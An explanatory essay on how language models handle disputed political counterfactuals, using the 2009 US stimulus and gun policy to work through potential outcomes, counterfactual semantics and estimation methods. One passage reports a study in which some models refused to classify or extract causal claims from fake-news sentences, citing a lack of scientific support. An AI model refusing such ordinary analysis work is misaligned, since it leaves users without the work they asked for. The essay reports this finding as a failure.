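# How language models should answer disputed claims about what a different policy would have done

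## Political counterfactuals and why they cannot be checked directly

A political counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened under a different policy or leader. People use such statements to assign credit and blame. A government's supporters argue that things would have gone worse without it, and its opponents argue the opposite. People now also put these arguments to language models, and often want the model to agree.

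Suppose a user asks a model to confirm that US unemployment in early 2010 would have been far worse without the previous year's stimulus law. The law, the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, raised federal spending and cut taxes during a deep recession. The user's claim compares two unemployment rates. The first is the actual rate, which government surveys put at an average of about 9.8% in the first quarter of 2010. The second is the rate the country would have had in that quarter without the law, which no survey could measure.

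The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic analysis for Congress, tried to estimate what unemployment would have been without the law. CBO's *Estimated Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act on Employment* (2010) puts the reduction in that quarter at 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points, so unemployment without the law would have been between 10.5% and 11.3%. CBO combined evidence on earlier, similar policies with mathematical models of the economy. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a left-leaning think tank, drew on a later CBO report to argue that millions more workers would have been out of work or on lower incomes without the law. It also noted that CBO had by then lowered the bottom of its range, partly to include the views of most economists.

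The user's claim therefore has real support, though whether 0.7 points counts as "far worse" is debatable. The estimate also depends on the year, and for 2014 CBO put the reduction in unemployment at 0.2 points or less.

Requests like this are a small part of chatbot use. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.30 million public conversations and found political content in 3.9% of them. Of the political messages, 64.7% sought information or an explanation and 9.4% expressed opinion or argument. A disputed "what if" could fall in either group, because Zu counts fact-checking as information seeking. Surveys disagree on how many people use chatbots for politics. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), about 56% of US adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. A 2026 poll in the newsletter Anchor Change found that 9%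 of voters had ever used AI to learn about politics or make a voting decision. Differences in wording may explain much of the gap. In the Anchor Change poll, 43% of voters who had used AI for political information or might do so said they would use it to check claims.

### What a counterfactual is

A counterfactual is an if-then statement about a hypothetical situation. Its "if" part, called the antecedent, states the change the speaker imagines. In the unemployment example, the antecedent is "if Congress had not passed the stimulus".

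The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses two sentences about the Kennedy assassination to separate counterfactuals from ordinary conditionals. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is an ordinary conditional, and it is true because somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a counterfactual, and as far as anyone knows it is false. Its truth depends on whether anybody else was ready to kill him, which the fact that he was assassinated does not settle.

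Many political claims are counterfactuals without an "if" in them. "The stimulus saved jobs" means roughly that fewer people would have had jobs without it. Philosophers no longer accept the simplest version of this translation as a full theory of causation, but the causal and counterfactual statements are close enough that a model has to treat them as much the same claim. Partisans have a stake in such claims. *Identifying attributions of causality in political text* (García-Corral, 2025) cites research showing that citizens play down their own party's responsibility for bad outcomes and play up its role in good ones.

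### Potential outcomes and the missing half of the data

Statisticians have a compact notation for the problem. Take some unit, such as a country, a state or a person, and an outcome Y, such as the unemployment rate. Write Y(1) for the outcome the unit would have with the policy and Y(0) for the outcome it would have without it. These are the unit's potential outcomes, and the effect of the policy on that unit is the difference:

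effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

For the United States in early 2010, Y(1) is 9.8%. CBO's range amounts to saying that the effect lay between −0.7 and −1.5 points.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, building on work by the statistician Donald Rubin, called this obstacle the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Nobody can observe the effect of a treatment on a single unit, because that would require seeing the same unit's outcome both with the treatment, Y(1), and without it, Y(0). A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one. Holland contrasts the pupil with somebody who flicks a light switch and feels sure that this turned on the light. That person assumes the room would otherwise have stayed dark, and would be less confident if the light had been flickering all evening. Most political cases are more like the flickering light,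 because unemployment, crime and prices all move a good deal on their own.

The table below shows the problem for four imaginary states, two of which passed a jobs law.

| State | Passed the law? | Y(1): unemployment with the law | Y(0): unemployment without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 6.1% | ? | ? |
| B | Yes | 7.4% | ? | ? |
| C | No | ? | 6.8% | ? |
| D | No | ? | 8.0% | ? |

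Half of the potential outcomes are missing, so every effect is missing too. Stef van Buuren's *Problem of causal inference* describes the missing share as at least half, because both outcomes are unknown before anyone acts.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to estimate the average effect across units instead of the effect on a single unit. The average effect equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0), and the two averages can be estimated from different units. In the table, unemployment averages 6.75% in the states with the law and 7.4% in the states without it, which suggests that the law lowered unemployment by 0.65 points. This holds only if A and B, without the law, would have had the same average unemployment as C and D. If A would instead have had 5.5% and B 6.9%, then the law raised unemployment by 0.6 points in A and 0.5 points in B, and the table would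 still be the same.

A premise that lets a researcher infer a causal effect from the data is called an identifying assumption, and the data cannot prove it. Assigning the law to states at random would make the premise much easier to believe, at least if there were many more than four states. Governments rarely assign laws at random, so researchers look for situations that resemble random assignment.

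Holland's other way around the problem is to assume that a unit would have stayed as it was. Scientists can often assume this about laboratory equipment, and people assume it in political arguments when they compare a country before and after a law. The assumption is badly wrong for the stimulus, because the recession was already pushing unemployment up when Congress acted. A critic who points out that unemployment rose after the law passed is assuming, without saying so, that Y(0) equals the rate before it. Because the law was national, there were also no states C and D to compare with, so CBO had to rely on past policies and models.

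### Four kinds of claim

Political argument mixes claims that need different evidence. Here are four kinds of claim, each with an example that people on the left might offer and one that people on the right might.

| Kind of claim | Left-wing example | Right-wing example |
|---|---|---|
| What a type of policy does on average | Requiring a permit to buy a gun reduces homicides. | Letting people carry guns without a permit reduces homicides. |
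| What one policy did in one place | Without the 2009 stimulus, US unemployment would have been far worse. | Without the 2017 tax cuts, US wages would have grown more slowly. |
| Whether an event would have happened without a cause | The victims of this shooting would be alive if the state had banned the rifle. | This murder would not have happened if the city had handed the killer to immigration officers. |
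| What another leader would have done | Fewer Americans would have died of covid-19 in 2020 under Hillary Clinton. | Russia would not have invaded Ukraine in 2022 if Donald Trump had been president. |

Claims about averages are the easiest to study, because many places can contribute data. RAND (2026), a nonprofit research organisation that spent a decade reviewing US gun policy, reports increased confidence that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce homicides. A claim about one policy in one place depends on a single outcome that no one observed. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tests language models on such claims by naming a policy, a country and a year and asking which way an outcome would have moved without the policy.

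Claims about a single event involve reasoning from an outcome back to its cause. Holland separates "the effects of causes" from "the causes of effects" and thinks statistics has far more to offer about the first. If a law cuts killings by a tenth, nine in ten still happen, so the law's average effect is weak evidence that it would have stopped one particular killing.

A different leader is a much bigger change than a different law. Another president would have brought other advisers and other policies, and foreign governments would have responded to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle from W. V. Quine about Julius Caesar commanding in the Korean War. Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults, depending on whether the speaker has in mind his ruthlessness or his weapons. Claims about modern presidents also depend on what the speaker holds fixed, though this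 is harder to notice.

A model can easily substitute one of these claims for another. For example, a user might ask whether a ban would have prevented a particular shooting, and the model might answer the easier question of what effect bans have on average across states.

### Disputes about effects and disputes about values

Two people can agree that the stimulus cut unemployment by one percentage point and still disagree about whether that was worth the extra public debt. Their disagreement is about values, so knowing Y(0), the unemployment rate without the stimulus, would not settle it. A dispute is causal if knowing Y(0) would settle it, but no one can observe Y(0).

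More political arguments may be about what policies would do than it appears. Smart, Morral and Schell (2021), in *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts*, surveyed 173 experts about 19 gun policies and ten outcomes. One group of 26 experts favoured permissive laws, and the other 147 favoured restrictive ones. Both groups cared most about reducing firearm suicides and homicides. They favoured different policies "almost exclusively" because they disagreed about what the policies would do. For example, stand-your-ground laws remove the duty to retreat before using force in self-defence. The typical permissive expert expected such a law to cut firearm homicides by 5%, while the typical restrictive expert expected it to raise them.

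This finding has limits. Smart and colleagues point out that experts may bend their estimates to fit the policies they already prefer, and the survey cannot show whether they do. The two groups' median answers also pointed in opposite directions on only six of 190 estimates. On gun taxes and purchase limits, the groups largely agreed about the measurable effects but disagreed sharply about the threat to privacy and the right to bear arms. The survey counts those threats as outcomes, but a disagreement over what threatens a right looks a lot like a disagreement about values.

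### What "contested" can mean

A counterfactual is contested when informed people disagree about it, usually along political lines. This covers three different situations, and gun policy has examples of each.

Sometimes there is little evidence about a policy's effects. RAND's 2026 review of gun policy research draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in its first edition, and still finds many areas without rigorous research. In 2021, Smart and colleagues found little or no evidence on how bans on assault-style weapons affect several outcomes people care about. On other questions, there are many studies but their results conflict. Researchers have argued since the 1990s over whether more guns lead to more or less crime, with each side publishing new analyses in reply to the other.

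Sometimes a dispute continues even when the evidence is fairly good. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) reports supportive evidence that stand-your-ground laws increase firearm violence, the opposite of what the permissive experts had expected. It also reports supportive evidence that laws on storing guns away from children reduce firearm homicides and self-injuries among young people. Many gun-rights advocates do not trust the source. Lee Williams, in *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND's gun policy report* (2026), published by the Second Amendment Foundation, dismisses the review because a foundation that Williams calls left-wing pays for it. The funding is a fair reason to look closely at how RAND chose and graded its studies, but it is not evidence about what the laws do.

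A question can also move from one of these situations to another. Laws requiring officials to issue concealed-carry permits to anyone who qualifies were central to the dispute over guns and crime. By 2023, RAND judged that the evidence supported the view that these laws increase firearm violence. If a model only calls the subject "contested", the user cannot tell which situation applies.

### Calibration

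Nobody can look up the answer to a counterfactual, so a good reply has to include a level of confidence. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches how often the claims prove right. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about seventy of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If it rains on only fifty, the forecaster is overconfident. Calibration is a property of many judgements taken together, so one dry day after a 70% forecast is very little evidence of poor calibration.

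Researchers can check a forecast for the next day once that day comes, but nobody will ever learn whether unemployment would have reached 11% without the stimulus. If a model says it is 80% sure that it would have, researchers have no outcome to score that answer against. Calibration on contested counterfactuals is therefore hard to measure, and the formulas researchers use for forecasts cannot be applied directly.

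### Where a model's answer comes from

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pre-training. The documents include many people's arguments about stimulus laws and gun control, and the model picks up which claims tend to go together. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open model families. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated strongly with the positions the models took (r = 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This pattern already appeared in most of the models before any further training, though the study covered few issues and its models were much smaller than leading commercial ones.

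Developers then train the model further on example answers and people's ratings of its replies, and this post-training can also change its politics. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares models before and after this stage and traces their preferences between countries to post-training. It leaves open whether post-training creates the preference or only makes an existing one show up in a multiple-choice test. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites evidence that political leanings are already present in pre-training data and that post-trained models tend to lean further left than the relatively neutral models they started from. Both accounts can be true, especially as country preferences and positions on welfare or migration may have different origins.

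Neither stage requires the model to weigh studies the way CBO or RAND does. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) warns that users may mistake a model's answer about cause and effect for a summary of the evidence when it partly reflects a leaning from training. Many chatbots can also search the web for actual estimates before they reply, but the answer then depends on what the search returns. A query about the stimulus might return CBO's range of 0.7 to 1.5 points, or only CBPP's conclusion that millions more people would have been out of work or on lower incomes.

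## Working out what is being compared with what

People rarely word a counterfactual claim to a model in a way that evidence could settle. They write "the stimulus saved the economy" or "the stimulus was a waste". Before looking for estimates, the model has to work out which two situations the speaker is comparing, because the answer can change with the comparison. Philosophers' standard account of counterfactuals is useful here because it makes that choice explicit.

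### Closest worlds

The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis explained counterfactual claims using possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have gone. On Stalnaker's version, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C holds in the world most like ours among those where A happened. To judge "if Congress had not passed the stimulus, unemployment would have reached 11%", we imagine the most similar world without the law and check whether unemployment reached 11% there.

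Stalnaker assumed that there is always a single closest world. Lewis objected with the example of two composers, the Frenchman Bizet and the Italian Verdi. If they had been compatriots, they might both have been French or both Italian, and neither world seems closer. Lewis's version, slightly simplified, therefore requires C to hold in all the closest worlds. On this version, "They would both have been French" is false, and so is "They would both have been Italian".

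"Without the stimulus" has the same problem. At least four worlds lack the law that Congress actually passed:

- Congress passes nothing, and everyone else does what they really did.
- Congress passes a smaller law.
- Congress passes tax cuts of the same cost instead.
- Congress passes nothing, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reacts by doing more to support the economy.

Unemployment could differ between the alternative worlds a speaker might have in mind, and resemblance to the real world is a poor guide to which one they mean. The philosopher Kit Fine showed the difficulty with the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button there would have been a nuclear holocaust". Most people would accept it. But a world where the button fails to work is far more like ours than a world in ruins, so the sentence is false if we simply judge it by the world most like ours in which Nixon pressed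 the button.

Lewis answered in 1979 by ranking the ways an imagined world can resemble the real one. Avoiding large breaks in the laws of nature comes first, then matching real history exactly for as long as possible. Rough resemblance after the change counts for little or nothing. Political scientists have a related standard, the minimal-rewrite rule, under which an imagined alternative should change as little of real history as possible. For the stimulus, a model should keep the recession of early 2009 as it was and then estimate how unemployment would have moved from there, without assuming that 2010 would have looked much the same.

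Hájek argues in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025) that this repair fails. Defining closeness as the smallest possible change implies that if someone had been at least seven feet tall, they would have been exactly seven feet tall. By the same logic, the closest smaller stimulus is one dollar smaller. That stimulus would obviously have worked just as well, but nobody who says "a smaller stimulus would have done the job" means a cut of one dollar.

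Hájek also asks people about the sentence "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy". Nearly all of them call it false, even though Rome may be the easier city to imagine visiting. They seem to require the consequence to hold for every possibility the "if" leaves open. If that is right, "without the stimulus, unemployment would have reached 11%" is true only if unemployment would also have reached 11% under the smaller law and under the tax cuts. A speaker can avoid this by saying which alternative they mean, and a model can specify the alternative for them.

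### "Would", "might" and "would probably"

The strength of a claim also depends on its verb. On Lewis's account, a "would" claim is true only if the outcome occurs in every closest world, while a "might" claim needs it to occur in only one. "Unemployment might have reached 11%" is therefore a very weak claim, and usually a safe one. "Would probably" falls between the two and requires some measure of how likely the different worlds were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that speakers mix these forms freely, for example by saying that a candidate who never ran probably would have won and might have won by a lot.

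Hájek defines all such claims by chance instead of resemblance. Take a time t shortly before the imagined change, when things could still have gone either way. Write ch(C | A) for the chance at that time of C given A. Then:

- "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true when ch(C | A) = 1.
- "If A had happened, it is p probable that C would have happened" is true when ch(C | A) = p.

Hájek calls t the fork time. For the stimulus, it might be early February 2009, days before the final votes in Congress. Moving the fork back to the November 2008 presidential election would bring in a different president, so the comparison would no longer be about the law.

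### Are most counterfactuals false?

The first of those definitions is so demanding that it makes most ordinary "would" claims false, and Hájek accepts this in *Most Counterfactuals are False*. Hájek argues that if a coin is never tossed, it is false to say "If someone had tossed it, it would have landed heads", because nothing settles how a chance process would have turned out. The same is true of a biased coin with a one-in-a-million chance of tails, since tails is still possible. Quantum physics leaves a tiny chance of strange outcomes almost everywhere, even that somebody who jumps will not come down, so the argument extends to most ordinary claims about what would have happened.

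The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb defends a version of the view that a very high chance of an outcome is enough to make it true that the outcome would happen. Hájek argues that this view leads to a contradiction. He imagines tossing the biased coin 100 million times. Each toss has a 0.999999 chance of heads, so on this view each would land heads, and therefore all 100 million would. But the chance of that is 0.999999 to the power of 100 million, or about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the expected number of tails is 100. The view therefore also implies that the coin would not land heads every time.

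Political claims face this uncertainty even if the laws of nature fix everything, because "no stimulus" doesn't specify what the Federal Reserve, the states and frightened consumers would have done. Many political counterfactuals also describe chains of events. If a chain has five steps, and each has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole chain has only about a 33% chance.

Other philosophers have resisted the conclusion in several ways. Kocurek, in *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, compares counterfactuals with claims about the future. Before a toss, "the coin will land heads" is unsettled, but that does not make it false. Kocurek argues that chance likewise leaves most counterfactuals unsettled. One difference is that the coin's landing will eventually settle the prediction, whereas nothing settles what would have happened.

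Boylan, in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism*, argues that Hájek's view would rule out ordinary knowledge of the future. Suppose a plate has slipped from somebody's hand, and an onlooker cannot tell which hand. The onlooker surely knows that it will smash. But if a tiny chance of a different outcome makes "would" claims false, it should also make "if it slipped from the left hand, it will smash" false. Boylan shows that, on plausible assumptions about knowledge, the onlooker then does not know that the plate will smash.

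Other replies allow for a definite truth about what would have happened, despite chance. Mellor (2018), in *Chances and Conditionals*, argues that chances are compatible with hidden factors that settle the outcome. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, proposes that there are facts about what would have happened that nothing more fundamental explains. Hájek rejects such facts in *Contra counterfactism*, and elsewhere objects that they are mysterious and far too numerous.

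A model does not have to settle this dispute, because even the facts Stefánsson posits would be unobservable. But the dispute is a reason to answer with a probability rather than a flat "true", which nobody could know to be correct. "Unemployment would probably have been higher" can be true on Hájek's view, and on the rival views it is still a reasonable way to report uncertain evidence.

A flat "false" is worse, because a user will hear it as support for the other side. But on Hájek's view, "unemployment would have been higher" and "unemployment would not have been higher" can both be false, for the same reason. Hájek does not think people should stop saying such things. Many counterfactuals are close enough to true for ordinary conversation, just as "France is hexagonal" is. When the evidence is overwhelming, a plain "yes" is fine.

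### How the comparison changes the verdict

People who accept the same facts can reach different verdicts if they have different alternatives in mind. In *Calculated Comparisons*, Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2024) tested this with an invented virus. Their first study had 240 participants, half of them US college students and half US adults recruited online. Everyone read that Hawaii introduced "Policy A" on day 5 and saw that cases there immediately began to fall.

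Participants also saw the curves for four places without the policy: Oregon, California and two islands, one in Japan and one in New Zealand. Cases kept rising in one pair, either the states or the islands, and fell in the other. The researchers told some participants that scientists expected the virus to behave similarly across US states, and told others the same about islands. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that the policy had caused Hawaii's decline.

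| Average rating that the policy caused the decline | Emphasised places where cases kept rising | Emphasised places where cases fell anyway |
|---|---|---|
| College students | 75.0 | 51.6 |
| Online adults | 75.4 | 39.9 |

Only the online adults reached opposite conclusions, while the students in the second group were undecided. The ratings closely followed what people thought would have happened without the policy. Among the online adults, those who thought cases would have fallen anyway gave an average rating of 24, and the rest gave 79. Existing opinions also had some influence, and a comparison swayed people less when it went against their beliefs.

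In a second study, 240 new participants imagined being politicians who supported or opposed the policy, and chose which graph to show on the evening news. Among students, 91% chose a graph with only one pair of comparison places, generally the pair that helped their case. Among online adults, 61% did so and 35% showed all the data. Participants' own politics did not predict their choices. Many of those who left out data then explained that the places they had picked were more like Hawaii.

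The results show how much depends on the comparison, but they do not show that people are gullible, because the data were much tidier than in real life and participants in the first study had a good reason to follow the scientists they read about. A user who defends a government by pointing to a worse-off neighbour, or attacks it by pointing to a better-off one, has already chosen a value for Y(0), the outcome without the policy. A model should name the comparison, ask whether the two places were on similar paths before the policy, and look at the places an opponent would pick.

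### Keeping the claim as the user made it

A model also has to understand a claim before judging it. In *Causally fooled in the name of being honest?* (2025), García Corral, Béchara and colleagues tested whether models can identify a causal claim even when it is untrue. In one example, a traveller could not land in Tokyo because Godzilla had taken over the runway. The sentence plainly states a cause and an effect, but Gemma-7b, a small Google model, replied that it was not causal, because Godzilla does not exist.

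The researchers gave nine models from 2023 and 2024 527 sentences from United Nations debates, about half of them causal. The models had to classify each sentence as causal or not and, if it was causal, identify the cause and the effect. The best two, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, classified 83% correctly. The researchers then tested the models on 50 sentences from stories that fact-checkers had flagged as fake news, and 50 about real events from late 2024, which were probably too recent to be in most of the models' training data.

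All nine models were less accurate on the fake news than on the debates, by between 2 and 19 percentage points. Untrue or sensitive content seems to have been the problem for some of them. Meta's largest Llama model lost 19 points on the fake news but only 3 on the recent events. GPT-4o lost 5 points on both, so falsehood probably had little to do with its errors. Each set had only 50 sentences, so 5 points is two or three sentences.

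Some models refused to process certain sentences, or reported no causal claim, explaining that the statement lacked scientific support. Others extracted the claim correctly and added a warning. García Corral and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally better at separating the two tasks, though the big Llama model is an exception. Newer models may well do better, but the mistake is still worth guarding against, because a model that changes "the stimulus saved ten million jobs" to "the stimulus saved some jobs" without saying so can agree with a claim the user never made.

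### Five things to pin down

A model can turn a slogan into a question by settling five things. The table applies them to "the stimulus saved the economy".

| Item | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative | No law, with the Federal Reserve free to react | Tax cuts of the same cost |
| Outcome | The unemployment rate | Total economic output |
| Place | The United States | The user's own state |
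| Time horizon | The first quarter of 2010 | The ten years after the law |
| Size | At least one percentage point | Enough to prevent a depression |

The readings in the first column give a question that researchers could try to answer: if Congress had passed no stimulus in February 2009, and the Federal Reserve had been free to react, would US unemployment in early 2010 have been at least one point higher? CBO's range of 0.7 to 1.5 points runs from below one point to above it, so the size the user has in mind matters. If the user means only half a point, the whole range supports the claim.

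Usually a model should state its reading of the claim and answer straight away. It might begin, "Compared with no stimulus at all, unemployment in early 2010 was probably lower", which lets the user correct the comparison if it is wrong. Asking first makes sense when the likely readings lead to different answers and nothing in the conversation shows which reading the user means. Someone who writes "the stimulus failed" may mean that it did nothing, or that tax cuts would have done more. If both answers are short, the model can give both instead of asking.

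A model could also easily be unfair by interpreting claims it favours as needing only a small effect to be true, and other claims as needing a large one. Each answer would look reasonable by itself. A model that reads "the stimulus saved the economy" as a claim about any reduction in unemployment should read "the tax cuts raised wages" as a claim about any increase in wages.

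## Estimating what a policy changed

Once a language model knows which two situations a user is comparing, it needs an estimate of Y(0), the outcome without the policy. The four main ways researchers estimate it are to assign the policy at random, compare changes across places, combine several places into an artificial comparison, or simulate the economy with equations. Each method relies on an identifying assumption, and a language model that knows the assumption can tell a user how much to trust the estimate.

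### Randomised trials

In 2008 Oregon had enough money to add some people to Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, but far more applied than it could cover. The state drew names by lottery, and researchers compared the winners with the losers. Only chance separated the two groups, so the losers' average outcome is a good estimate of how the winners would have fared without the offer. The winners used more health care and had less depression and less medical debt. Researchers found no significant improvement in their blood pressure or cholesterol, and people on both sides of the argument over Medicaid now cite the study.

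The identifying assumption is that the groups differ only by chance and by the policy. It fails if more people drop out of one group than the other, or if the policy also affects people who did not get it, for example because lottery winners fill up doctors' appointments. A reader can check whether the groups looked alike at the start, how many people the researchers lost track of, and how many took up the offer. Many of Oregon's lottery winners never enrolled, so winning had a smaller effect than having insurance.

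### Difference-in-differences

Without random assignment, researchers often compare changes instead of levels. Suppose some states pass a jobs law and others do not, and unemployment moves like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with the law | 8.0% | 7.0% | −1.0 |
| States without it | 7.5% | 7.0% | −0.5 |

A supporter will say that the law cut unemployment by a full point. An opponent will say that both groups ended at 7.0%, so the law did nothing. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts one change from the other:

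effect = (after − before, with the law) − (after − before, without it) = −1.0 − (−0.5) = −0.5

The estimate sets Y(0) for the first group at 7.5%, its starting rate minus the half-point fall in the other states. It relies on the parallel trends assumption that without the law, both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount. If the first group's rate would have fallen by 0.8 points without the law, the law's true effect was only 0.2 points.

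The parallel trends assumption can fail for several reasons. States often pass a law after an unusually bad year, and the next year tends to be closer to normal even without a new law. A state may change other policies at the same time, or employers may move across the border. A graph of several years before the law helps readers check whether the two groups were already drifting apart, which would make them a poor comparison. Researchers can also rerun the calculation as if the law had passed three years earlier, which should give an estimated effect of roughly zero. Neither check is proof, since something else can change in the year the law passes. Much of the long argument over right-to-carry gun laws is about which states make a fair comparison.

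### Simulating the 2009 stimulus

The 2009 stimulus reached every state, so economists mostly estimated its effect by simulation. They write equations linking government spending, income, output and jobs, estimate most of them from past data, and run them with and without the policy. The identifying assumption is that the equations still hold in the imagined situation. This assumption is most doubtful when the policy or the economy is unlike anything in the past data. A reader can test it only indirectly, by checking whether economists using different kinds of equations get similar answers.

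The most disputed simulation came out on 10 January 2009, shortly before Barack Obama took office. Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, two of his economic advisers, assumed a package of slightly more than $775 billion and applied a multiplier to each part of it. A multiplier is the number of dollars by which total output (GDP) rises for each dollar of spending or tax cuts. For late 2010, they used multipliers of 1.57 for government purchases and 0.99 for tax cuts, which together implied that the package would raise GDP by 3.7%. Using a rule of thumb that each 1% increase in GDP adds a million jobs, they estimated that the package would add about 3.7 million. They projected unemployment of 7.0% at the end of 2010 with the package and 8.8% without it.

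Congress passed a law of about that size, but unemployment was still about 9.5% at the end of 2010, higher than Romer and Bernstein had projected without a stimulus. In the House Ways and Means Committee's *As Romer/Bernstein Report Reaches Its First Birthday* (2010), Republicans had already compared the 10% rate of December 2009 with the promised jobs and concluded that the law had failed. A Heritage Foundation chart in the Senate Finance Committee's *Unemployment* (2010) plotted the two projections against the actual rate.

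### Why the missed forecast does not show that the law failed

Romer and Bernstein guessed how high unemployment would go without the law and how much the law would lower it. Actual unemployment was 2.5 percentage points above their projection, and the errors in the two guesses add up to that gap. The table shows how much of the gap comes from each error for different true effects of the law, including the lowest and highest that CBO later estimated for that quarter.

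| True reduction in unemployment | Unemployment without the law | Error about the economy (they projected 8.8%) | Error about the law (they projected a 1.8-point cut) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 points (CBO's low estimate) | 9.8% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 points (CBO's high estimate) | 11.4% | 2.6 | −0.1 |

The unemployment figures are consistent with every row. If the last row is right, Romer and Bernstein estimated the law's effect almost exactly but badly underestimated the recession. Even if the law did nothing, they must have been too optimistic about the economy. Anyone who treats the missed forecast as proof that the law failed is assuming that Y(0) was 8.8%, a figure that comes from the forecast they are criticizing and was never measured.

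There is separate evidence that the recession was worse than Romer and Bernstein expected. The president's Council of Economic Advisers later reported that job losses had sped up to almost 750,000 in January 2009 alone, a figure nobody had when they published. Romer and Bernstein had also noted that some private forecasters expected unemployment of up to 11% without action.

None of this shows that the law worked. A defender can excuse any policy by blaming the recession for every bad number. Two weeks before the law was signed, the Joint Economic Committee's *Romer and Bernstein Analysis of Stimulus Effects* (2009) complained that the projection gave no useful standard for measuring results. That complaint was fair, and it is also a reason not to use the projection to judge that the law failed.

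### CBO's estimates and the multipliers behind them

CBO's *Estimated Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* (2012) estimates that, on average in 2010, the act raised the number of people employed by 0.7 million to 3.3 million and lowered the unemployment rate by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Measured in full-time-equivalent jobs, which also count longer hours for people who already had work, the increase is 0.9 million to 4.7 million. Two users can therefore cite the same table, one to say that the stimulus created 700,000 jobs and the other to say that it created 4.7 million.

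CBO reached these figures by giving each part of the law a low and a high multiplier.

| Part of the law | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Federal purchases of goods and services | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Money for states to spend on infrastructure | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Benefits and similar payments to individuals | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Two-year tax cuts for people on low and middle incomes | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| One-year tax cut for people on higher incomes | 0.1 | 0.6 |

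Each multiplier is the product of a direct and an indirect effect. If someone receives a dollar in benefits and spends 80 cents of it, the direct effect is 0.8. The indirect effect covers what happens next, which may include shops hiring staff who then spend their wages, or government projects drawing workers and materials away from private firms. CBO set the indirect multiplier at between 0.5 and 2.5, so the dollar of benefits adds between 40 cents and $2 to GDP.

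The top of the range for the indirect effect is five times the bottom, and the high job estimates are also about five times the low ones. Most of the disagreement about jobs therefore comes from uncertainty about the size of the indirect effect. CBO chose that range by judgement to cover most economists' views, so it is not a statistical margin of error, and its midpoint is not necessarily the best estimate.

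In November 2011 CBO cut its smallest indirect multiplier from 1.0 to 0.5. Largely because of that change, its estimate of the cut in unemployment for early 2010 went from 0.7–1.5 percentage points to 0.3–1.5. A language model that finds only the 2010 report will give users a minimum effect more than twice CBO's revised figure. More years of data did little to narrow the range. CBO's *Estimated Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* (2014) repeats the revised figures for 2010.

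Users may also quote a count of actual jobs. Organisations that received stimulus money reported that it paid for 213,094 full-time-equivalent jobs in the last quarter of 2011. This count doesn't measure the law's effect on employment, because some of those people would have had work anyway and the reports cover only about a fifth of the law's cost. They leave out tax cuts, benefits and any jobs that came from the recipients' spending. CBO's estimate for that quarter was 0.4 million to 2.6 million.

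### The case that the stimulus did much less

Some economists prefer general-equilibrium models, which start from assumptions about how individual people and firms make decisions. Government spending usually has a smaller effect in these models, because people expect higher taxes later and spend less now. John Cogan, Tobias Cwik, John Taylor and Volker Wieland used one of these models in *New Keynesian versus Old Keynesian Government Spending Multipliers* (2010), and found effects on GDP and jobs about a sixth as large as Romer and Bernstein's.

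CBO gives several reasons for not relying on such models here. The basic versions assume that everyone can work as many hours as they like at the going wage, which is odd for a year with 10% unemployment. Many of the models also assume that interest rates rise as output grows, which discourages private investment. CBO estimates that in normal times higher interest rates would cancel roughly two-thirds of a stimulus's effect over two years. In 2009 the Federal Reserve was holding rates near zero and did not want to raise them, so higher rates should have cancelled much less of the effect.

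Historical data do not settle the matter. CBO cites a survey by the economist Valerie Ramey in which estimates of the indirect multiplier range from −0.3 to 3.6, with most between 0.5 and 2.0. Several of the studies average between 0.5 and 1.0, but they cover long periods in which interest rates were mostly well above zero. Many also rely on wartime spending, because it has little to do with the state of the economy. Rationing during the Second World War may have held down private spending, and there was no such rationing in 2009.

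Other researchers compared states that got more stimulus money with states that got less. Timothy Conley and Bill Dupor estimated in a 2011 working paper that the law saved about 450,000 state and local government jobs but reduced private employment by about a million jobs. Their private-sector estimate was imprecise, and other versions of their analysis showed a net gain in jobs. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and colleagues (2012) found that each $100,000 in extra Medicaid money for states produced 3.8 years of employment, most of it outside government, health and education. State comparisons also miss anything that affected the whole country equally, such as the later cost of the debt.

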